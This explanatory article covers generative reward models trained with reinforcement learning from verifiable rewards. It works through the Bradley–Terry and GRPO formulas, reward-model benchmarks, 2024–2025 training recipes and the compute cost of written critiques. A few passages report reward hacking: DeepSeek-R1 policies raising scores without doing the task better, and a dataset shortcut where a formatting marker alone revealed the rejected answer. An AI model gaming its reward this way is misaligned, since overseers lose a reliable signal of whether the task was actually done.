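# Generative reward models trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and the cost of their preference labels

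## Reward models, preference labels and verifiable rewards

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers use its predictions to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among answers a language model has already written. They need reward models because nobody can write down a rule for most of what people want from an answer. A short program can check a sum, but it can't check whether a reply to a nervous speaker is kind, useful and about the right length. Most people who see two such replies can still pick the one they like better.

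Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made reward models common, depends on that ability to pick. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

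### From one preference pair to a trained model

A preference label starts from a preference pair, which is a prompt with two candidate answers. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. If an annotator reads both and picks the warmer one, the record of that choice is a preference label.

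A binary preference label holds one bit of information, so it doesn't record how much better the preferred reply was, or why. Some annotation projects also record the strength of the preference, often on a five-point scale, but most trainers discard it and use only which reply was preferred. Meta included the gap between ratings in the training formula for its language model Llama 2, but Lambert recounts that the team removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

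The reward model learns from many such labels to judge pairs that no annotator has seen, and developers then use it in two ways. One is policy training, in which the language model being trained (the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will drift towards answers that score well but that people would not like. Trainers limit this drift with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model.

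In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the system returns the top one. This involves no training and requires only a ranking. Policy training requires a number for every answer, and the size of the gaps between the numbers affects how far the weights move.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar reward model, which many papers call discriminative, outputs one number per answer. Developers usually build it by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation at the last token into a score *r*. Tokens are the word fragments that these models read and write.

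The annotator gave a choice and no score, so training needs a formula that links the two. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, supplies it. Each item in a comparison has a hidden strength *p*, and the chance that item *a* beats item *b* is *p_a* / (*p_a* + *p_b*). Writing each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r* gives

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r_a* − *r_b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

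The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator actually chose:

loss = −log σ(*r_a* − *r_b*), where *a* is the preferred answer.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply at 1.2 and the blunt one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the warm reply. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had picked the blunt reply, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or about 1.17.

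The gradient of this loss pushes on the two scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite of the label, which is 0.31 when the label agrees with the model and 0.69 when it disagrees. If a label disagrees with the model only because the annotator clicked the wrong button, it therefore pushes on the scores more than twice as hard as the correct label would have.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.2 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 1.2 on another.

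### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary text output. Its input contains instructions on how to judge, the user's prompt, and the two answers, named A and B. Generative reward models come in two forms.

In the simpler form, the model predicts the label, "A" or "B", as its next token. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as −log π(*w* = *l* | *s*), where *s* is the whole input, *w* the token the model writes, *l* the letter the annotator chose, and π the probability the model assigns. This is the same next-token loss used to train language models. If the model puts 69% on the right letter, the loss is again 0.37. The model takes both answers as input, so it can compare them directly, but their order can influence the result. A scalar model is immune to this fault, known as position bias, because it scores each answer separately.

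In the second form, the model writes a critique before its verdict. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, which has one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the final choice. An off-the-shelf chatbot can do this without special training, a practice researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for it from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt asks for a short comparison of the two answers, then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the judge to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

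Having a reward model write out its reasons creates two problems. First, a preference label specifies only the verdict, and there is generally no correct critique to copy, so next-token training on labels alone cannot teach the model to write a good one. Second, policy training needs a numerical reward, but the model produces text. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a common workaround is to compare each new answer with a reference answer from the same policy and use the probability that the reward model gives to the new answer's letter as the reward. They report that this probability often collapses after a written critique, which makes it a poor measure of how large the win was. Their own method compares the sampled answers with each other and counts each one's wins.

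### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write text for which no example answer exists, if something can check the end result. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks it with a rule. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open language models, introduced the name. It kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

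When a policy works through an arithmetic problem, a program can extract its final number and compare it with the stored answer. In *Tulu 3*, a match earned a reward of 10 and anything else earned 0, less the KL penalty for drift. The program doesn't check the working, so a correct answer reached through faulty steps earns the full 10. About 30,000 prompts had checkers of this sort, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion version stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

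The developers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the rule's, and the results were noisier than with the rule alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The company left learned reward models out of mathematics and code because they led to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which a policy finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. There, too, a program checked the final answer, which the policy had to place in a box, and a second rule rewarded the correct format.

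Most questions have no stored answer, but a preference label can serve as one when the task is to judge a pair of responses. The rule then checks whether the model's verdict matches the label. This is how RLVR came to be used for training reward models.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 on its own does not tell the algorithm whether the policy did better than it usually does. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), answers that question with a second large network, which it trains to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the second network. For each question the policy samples a group of outputs, or rollouts (64 of them in that work), and each rollout's reward counts only relative to its group:

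advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO uses clipping to remove the incentive for large changes in a token's probability in a single update, and it also applies a KL penalty.

In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for RLVR, where an answer checker assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two of eight rollouts on the arithmetic problem reach 42. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct,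 it gets about +2.65. When a fraction *p* of the group is correct, each correct rollout's advantage is the square root of (1 − *p*) / *p*, which grows as *p* falls.

When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from them, however much computing time they took. Training therefore needs questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

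The normalization has two side effects. Giving a correct answer a reward of 10 instead of 1 does not change the advantage, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. When a scalar reward model supplies the rewards, subtracting the group mean also removes any constant that the model adds to the scores of all answers to one prompt. This constant is the only part of the scores that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined.

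### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually grade a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it ranks the known better answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%. The measure ignores margins, so scoring the better answer 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher.

*RewardBench* (2024) set the format that later reward model benchmarks followed. Each of its 2,985 prompts has a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Some examples pair working code with buggy code.

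Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected that benchmark builders often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model can detect small errors of substance regardless of style. The same model writes both answers in most pairs, and each answer appears in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. In one example, a scalar reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the false answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer about a 50% chance of being preferred to the altered copy and a 46% chance of being preferred to the longer false answer. Where the wrong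 answer had the more attractive style, leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, which is below chance.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In every domain except ties, the model must pick the one right answer from four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25% and makes a score of 60% much better than the same score on RM-Bench. The ties domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

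*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two more benchmarks that matter for generative reward models. JudgeBench tests language models as judges on difficult pairs of responses in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. VL-RewardBench tests reward models that read images as well as text. It covers general queries, spotting claims that the image does not support, and complex reasoning.

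A reward model with high accuracy does not always produce a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their own benchmark predicted best-of-N results well but predicted the results of policy training less reliably. Performance after training could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

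### Competing proposals

Preference labels cost money and annotators often disagree, so choosing a reward model also involves deciding where its labels should come from. Some researchers want reward models that generate written reasoning before giving a judgment. Others would keep scalar models and spend the effort on better labels. A third proposal is to replace most human labels with pairs whose better answer is known in advance, the model's own judgments, or preferences learned from other kinds of data. A fourth is to have annotators record their reasons along with their choices.

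General accounts of the field disagree about how well generative reward models perform compared with other reward models. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his textbook that they tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that on some reasoning tasks they typically beat scalar models built from the same base model, especially in best-of-N selection. Both could be right, since leaderboards mix models of different sizes and training data, and a same-base comparison removes at least some of those differences.

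## The case for reward models that reason in words

Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model that can write, then use it only to produce a number. Supporters of generative reward models think this wastes much of what the model can do. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, point out that a scalar model must do all its reasoning about an answer in a single forward pass of the input through the network's layers.

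Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example of an error that a model can miss when it scores a solution in one pass. In a word problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, which costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when taken together. A language model's solution priced the pair at $8, as if the two together normally cost $10, and concluded that Tim saves $42. The right answer is $34. A scalar model scored the solution 0.999 out of 1 for correctness. A generative model checked it line by line, wrote that the two services come to $20, or $16 after the discount, and scored it 0.0015. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often scalar models make this kind of mistake.

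A generative reward model's criteria are also easier to change. A scalar model learns its standard for a good answer from its training labels, so a developer who wants a different standard generally has to retrain it. A generative model takes its instructions in the prompt, so the developer can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences. The form of the judgement is flexible too. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that a critique can give a single answer a score out of five or compare two answers, and can suggest improvements. The survey counts this flexibility among the main attractions of the approach.

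Then there is computation. A scalar model does the same amount of work on an easy answer as on a hard one of the same length, whereas a generative model can write a longer critique when the case is difficult. Developers can also run it several times on the same input, since sampling gives a different critique each time, and combine the results. For a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a solution is correct, Zhang and colleagues average over *K* critiques:

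score = (1/*K*) × the sum over *i* = 1 to *K* of P("Yes" | problem, solution, critique *i*).

A generative reward model can sample several critiques and take a majority vote on their verdicts, so an error in one critique can be corrected by the others. A scalar reward model gives the same score each time it runs on the same input, so running it again doesn't improve the result.

The last argument is that people can read the reasons. *R1-Reward* (2025), which trains a reward model for images and text, argues that a bare score makes it hard to understand where the reward came from. In an example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the names of two ocean animals. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge chooses B, and its critique repeatedly praises B for being more detailed. Anyone reading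 the critique can see that the judge favored extra detail when the user had asked for two animals, which a score of 0.7 for B would not have shown.

This benefit depends on the critique being the real basis of the verdict, which training on preference labels alone doesn't guarantee.

### Prompted judges

Researchers were prompting language models to judge answers by 2022, as in *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) systematically compared such judgements with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because they wanted a cheaper way to evaluate chatbots than asking people. They prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to compare pairs of answers, and checked its verdicts against about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people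 agreed with each other.

The same experiments revealed several faults. To test for position bias, the researchers generated two similar answers to each question with the same model, then asked for a verdict with the answers in each order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%. The test was hard, because even people would struggle to choose between some of the answers. The researchers also padded 23 answers by repeating their numbered lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

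The results on math problems matter most for the argument about reasoning. On ten problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, including on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut them to 3. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how much relevant reasoning it writes down first.

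In 2024, prompted judges were still generally less accurate than trained scalar models at predicting preferences, as Ankner and colleagues acknowledge, so the obvious next step was to train the judges.

### Training a model to check solutions

Zhang and colleagues trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems and word puzzles. Each solution is either right or wrong, so the training data had correctness labels instead of preferences. In their direct design, the model reads a problem and a solution and predicts "Yes" or "No" as its next token, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. In their second design, the model writes a step-by-step check of the solution before answering.

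The second design needs example checks for training. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them. They gave it a reference solution to work from, much as Zheng and colleagues had done with their judge, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. That filter alone would have let through too much bad reasoning, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They then trained smaller models from Google's Gemma family on the remaining checks, without the reference solutions. By default they also included correct solutions in the training data, and learning to solve problems made the models better at checking solutions.

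The paper's best-known result is a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 73% with one attempt per problem, so some of the rise comes from having many attempts to choose from, which would help any decent checker. The comparison with a scalar checker is more informative. On university-level abstract algebra, the generator scored 37.9% with one attempt, 50% when a scalar model picked among its attempts, and 53.5% when the critique-writing model picked. On elementary mathematics, the critique-writing model beat the scalar one by only half a point. Both checkers had trained only on grade-school problems, so the gap was wider where the test was further from the training data.

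The direct design, which predicts "Yes" or "No" without writing out a check first, did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the reasoning.

Training also mattered. The fine-tuned Gemma models beat Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge, although Gemini was more capable and had generated their training examples.

### A critique followed by a score

Ankner and colleagues moved from right-or-wrong solutions to preferences and kept the scalar output. Their model, CLoud, has one output layer for text and a second for the score. It reads a prompt and one answer and writes a critique, then the second layer computes a score from all three. That score can be used directly as the reward in policy training.

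Training has three steps. The researchers first fine-tune the model to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. They then replace those critiques with ones the fine-tuned model writes itself, for every answer in the training set. Finally, they train the scalar layer on the new critiques with the Bradley–Terry loss, while continuing to train the model to write them. When the researchers skipped the second step and trained the scalar layer on the larger model's critiques, accuracy fell significantly, probably because those critiques differed from the ones the layer receives in use.

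On RewardBench, CLoud beat a scalar model built from the same base by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points at 70 billion. In the chat and safety categories, the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model also beat the 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

The gains shrank when the models had to pick answers. Ankner and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 difficult user requests, had each reward model choose one, and measured how often the chosen answer beat one from a fixed opponent. CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger. The judge was Llama-3.1-405B, which had also supplied the preference labels and the original critiques, so even these modest gains partly reflect how well CLoud learned that model's preferences.

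The workshop version of *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, 2024) adds that a scalar model typically captures the average preference of a group, whereas a model that writes a critique can reason about several different preferences. That is plausible, but training data labelled by a single model is poorly suited to testing it.

### When the model trained without reasoning

Mahan and colleagues dropped the scalar layer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained it to read two answers and write "A" or "B". One version gave the letter immediately, while others wrote a critique first. Those versions needed good critiques, but the data contained only labels.

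Their solution adapted a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. The model writes critiques and verdicts for the training pairs, and the label sorts them into those that reached the right verdict and those that did not. One version, STaR-SFT, simply trains the model to imitate its own successful critiques. STaR-DPO also uses the failures. It applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. For each critique with its verdict, define

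*s* = β × log(π(critique, verdict) / π_ref(critique, verdict)),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(*s_right* − *s_wrong*). This has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss, but here it compares two critiques of the same pair, and the critique that led to the right verdict has to win.

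Mahan and colleagues trained models separately on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each model on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which does not closely resemble either dataset. For the critique-writing models, they took a majority vote over 32 samples.

| Model | Trained on UltraFeedback: same dataset | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: same dataset | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench reasoning questions |
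|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, with critique | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Generative, no critique | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Generative, STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The right-hand half of the table complicates the case for generative models. After training on thousands of labelled examples from UltraInteract, the model that wrote only a letter was excellent on that dataset but scored almost six points below the untrained judge on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which test a slightly different kind of reasoning. The scalar model did worse than chance. STaR-DPO gave up about four points on UltraInteract but beat the untrained judge by more than ten on RewardBench.

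The letter-only model, which wrote no reasoning, had much the same weakness as the scalar model, so text output alone doesn't make a reward model generalize. The effect also depends on the data. With UltraFeedback, the letter-only model scored slightly higher than the untrained judge, 78.9% to 77.8%.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. STaR-SFT, which imitated the model's own successful critiques, scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback and about the same as the untrained judge on RewardBench. Another version, trained on critiques that a model had written after seeing the correct verdict, matched STaR-DPO on the training datasets but fell below the untrained judge on RewardBench. Training entirely on GPT-4's critiques gave 70.5% on RewardBench, about seven points below the untrained judge.

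Mahan and colleagues suspect that training on another model's critiques fails because the trained model can't produce the same sort of reasoning on unfamiliar questions. That fits what Ankner and colleagues found when they trained their scalar layer on another model's critiques. It fits less well with *Generative Verifiers*, where Gemma models trained on Gemini's checks could handle harder mathematics than their training data contained. This may be because checks of a calculation vary less in style than judgments of a chat reply.

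None of the three training projects of 2024 used preference labels from people. Zhang and colleagues used known answers, and Ankner and colleagues used an AI labeller. UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI model, and UltraInteract pairs correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning. The projects' results are good evidence that written reasoning helps a model reproduce a given standard, but weaker evidence that it helps a model predict what people like.

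STaR-DPO is close to reinforcement learning, since the model generates critiques and learns from whether the verdict was right. Zhang and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning itself as future work, and projects such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 used it in 2025.

### What developers say they use

Research papers now often describe generative reward models as the successors to scalar ones. Wang and colleagues open *RRC*, published in August 2026, by announcing a "paradigm shift" from scalar to generative models. They support this with research on new methods rather than figures on adoption by developers, and they later write that both kinds are in common use.

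Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is better evidence of practice because it describes the developer's own training of Beam, an open-weight language model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection used a generative reward model as the main source of reward for helpfulness in conversation. The reward model compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt on nine attributes, such as correctness, focus and tone. It then returns one of five levels, which the trainers convert to a number between 0 and 1. Reflection calibrates the reward model against fresh human judgements.

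Even Reflection uses this reward model for only part of the grading. Programs check whether answers follow formatting instructions, and other judges apply lists of criteria written for particular tasks. The training produced a teacher model, and the released Beam learned by imitating it, so the reward model influenced Beam only indirectly.

Beam shows that a generative reward model can serve as the main reward for conversation in a large training run. One company's choice is very little evidence of how many others have made it, and the claim that generative models have displaced scalar ones in industry remains unproven. Showing that generative models are better would not prove that developers use them, or vice versa.

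### The price of a critique

A scalar reward model scores an answer in one forward pass. A generative reward model processes the same text and then needs another pass for every token it generates. These passes must run in sequence because each token depends on those before it, so the delay grows with the length of the critique.

In the ocean-animals example, STaR-DPO's critique of two very short answers is about 130 words long, or around 170 tokens. The reported scores use 32 votes, so a single verdict would take more than 5,000 tokens. A scalar model would need two short passes, one per answer.

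Voting over several critiques doesn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. Mahan and colleagues found that 32 votes added between 1.6 and 4.9 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset and test. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, averaging over several critiques added at most 0.7 points on reasoning questions. Zhang and colleagues report that on competition mathematics, their model needed only five candidate solutions to match a scalar checker choosing among 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. This saves work in generating solutions, but at 32 critiques per solution, checking those five takes 160 critiques, compared with 32 passes of the scalar model.

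The computation required can grow even faster in policy training, because the reward model has to judge every rollout. A group of eight answers needs eight scalar scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts, and a group of 64 takes 2,016. Wang and colleagues consider this prohibitive for large groups and propose comparing each answer with a few fixed reference answers instead. Reflection uses one reference answer per prompt, so 64 answers need 64 verdicts.

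In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checking for systems that must handle many requests. In a cascade, a model that uses little compute handles most cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a model that uses more. It is less clear whether the extra compute is worthwhile in policy training, since Wang and colleagues found that a generative model's lead over a scalar one at ranking answers largely disappeared when they used its verdict probabilities as rewards.

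## How reinforcement learning trains a generative reward model on labelled pairs

Reinforcement learning makes the STaR-DPO method continuous, so the model keeps learning from critiques it has just written. Several research groups began training generative reward models this way in spring 2025.

### One training step

In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, the reward model receives the warm reply as A and the blunt reply as B. The dataset's label is A, but the model isn't given it. The model samples eight rollouts, each with a critique and a verdict. Suppose six verdicts are A and two are B.

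A program then scores each rollout. Wang and colleagues give a common scoring rule in *MSRL*. A rollout earns a format reward of 1 if the critique and the verdict are in their proper tags, and an accuracy reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. Each reward is otherwise 0, and the total is their sum.

The format reward matters mostly early in training. Once all eight rollouts follow the layout, it adds 1 to every total, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried adding a format reward in *RM-R1* and found no significant difference, because their model had already learned the layout.

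That leaves six accuracy rewards of 1 and two of 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are

- for each match: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
- for each miss: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.

RM-R1's rule gives +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, which leads to exactly the same advantages.

The update applies these advantages to the critique as well as the verdict, so the model can learn to write useful critiques without being shown examples. However, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad critique that happens to end in the right letter gets the same +0.58 as a good one.

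A KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. The full objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. RM-R1 used 0.001. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used 0.08 for DeepSeek-GRM. They tried four values between 0 and 0.08 and found the largest the most stable. With too small a penalty, the model's performance tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench. They gave no format reward and relied on the penalty to preserve the layout.

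If all eight rollouts had chosen A, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the label and eight critiques the developer had paid for.

### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button, so the dataset lists B as the preferred reply. The rollouts are the same as before, but the two that preferred the blunt reply now match the label and get +1.73 each, while the six that preferred the warm reply get −0.58 each. Every advantage has the same size as before but the opposite sign, so the wrong label trains the model in exactly the opposite direction from the correct one.

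A wrong label affects a scalar model differently, because the Bradley–Terry loss produces its largest gradient when a label contradicts a confident model. In this example, the right and wrong labels produce equally strong GRPO updates, and the wrong label would have had no effect if all eight rollouts had chosen A. So under GRPO, wrong labels harm training mainly on pairs where the reward model's own verdicts are split.

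The word "verifiable" can be misleading here, because a preference label records an annotator's opinion. A program that checks a verdict against the label only establishes that the two agree. Another annotator might have chosen the opposite label, and a program couldn't detect a mistake by either of them. By contrast, anyone can check the stored answer to an arithmetic problem by redoing the calculation.

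Some of the labels used in this training are based on facts. For *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) assembled about 420,000 pairs. They built 180,000 of them from questions with known answers, using a rule to find one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o labelled another 80,000, and the remaining 160,000 came from two existing collections, Skywork-Reward and Tülu 3. So at least 62% of the labels did not come from a person choosing between two answers. On the pairs with known answers, a judgment that agrees with the label is correct, and RLVR works much as it does in mathematics.

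A model can also match labels for reasons unrelated to quality. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork collection, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker and no preferred answer did. A reward model could have earned full reward on those pairs just by detecting the marker. They removed those pairs before training.

### The recipes of 2025

The main methods all use the training step above. They differ in what the model writes before its verdict, what it learns before reinforcement learning, and which pairs it trains on. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy, without voting, of one large model from each project.

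| Reward model | Starting model | Training before reinforcement learning on the listed pairs | Data for reinforcement learning | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | 1.07 million general instructions, 186,000 filtered critiques | 237,000 examples | 86.0% |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 8,700 critiques from stronger models | 64,000 pairs | 91.4% |
| Reward Reasoning Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | Pool of about 420,000 pairs | 91.2% |
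| ReasonGRM | QwQ-32B | Imitation of selected critiques from a first round of reinforcement learning | Hard cases from about 80,000 pairs | 92.3% |

The last column is a poor guide to which recipe is best, because the starting models differ. QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, scored 90.4% before ReasonGRM's training began, so the whole recipe added 1.9 points. RM-R1 added 5.6 points to a starting model that scored 85.8%. JudgeLRM, another judge from 2025, scored 75.2% in Chen, Li and colleagues' comparison, but we can't tell from that score alone how much of the gap comes from its recipe.

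**DeepSeek-GRM** writes its own criteria, which its developers call principles, then critiques the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. This pointwise scoring lets the same model judge one or more answers. During reinforcement learning on two or more answers, the model receives a reward of +1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, including when that answer ties for first place.

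A preliminary experiment explains why the researchers were interested in principles. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% when it wrote its own principles before judging, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The filter kept principles that had led to the correct answer on the same questions, so the experiment shows that good principles exist, but not that a model can find them unaided. Reinforcement learning was meant to train the model to find them by rewarding principles that led to the right scores. Without principles, the finished model's average over several benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

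DeepSeek-GRM votes by adding up the scores each answer receives across samples. With 32 samples, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which separates close answers better than a single score out of ten. Voting raised the model's RewardBench accuracy from 86.0% to 88.5%. Accuracy reached 90.4% when a second, scalar model predicted which sampled judgments were correct and the vote used only the half it rated highest.

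RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, the model solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. To teach this, Chen, Li and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write example critiques. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being shown the correct answer. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate 8,700 of these critiques, then trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs, with seven rollouts per pair.

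An example from RM-R1 shows what the imitation stage can add. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list that includes vision loss and "painful red or yellow skin lesions", which are untypical according to RM-R1's critique. Answer B lists fewer symptoms and explains them. A model trained without the imitation stage produced a critique praising A as organized and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose B.

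Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement that Chen, Li and colleagues report on RewardBench, although they conclude that it is insufficient alone. With a plain prompt and no example critiques, it raised the starting model's score from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised the score to 90.1%, then sorting prompts into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8%, and imitation raised it to 91.4%. Imitation may matter more for stability. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply towards the end of training without imitation and rose smoothly with it.

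**Reward Reasoning Model** uses no example critiques. Guo, Chi and colleagues gave their model a standard judging prompt and the +1 or −1 reward, and it learned to reason about pairs through training. However, the method still depends on examples of reasoning, because the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That earlier training used 800,000 examples, according to Chen, Li and colleagues.

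Training changed how the model judged answers. Guo and colleagues counted outputs containing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which they took as signs of different kinds of reasoning. The share of outputs with signs of self-checking rose from 53% to 63%, while the share with signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. The untrained model usually analysed each answer once and then summed up, whereas the trained one went back and forth between them. Word counts are a crude measure, but accuracy also rose when the researchers let the model write for longer.

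**ReasonGRM** selects critiques by how confidently the model wrote them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, first train a model with reinforcement learning and have it write several critiques for each pair. Among those with the right verdict, they keep the one with the highest score on

R* = (average probability of the critique's tokens) × (average probability of the verdict's tokens).

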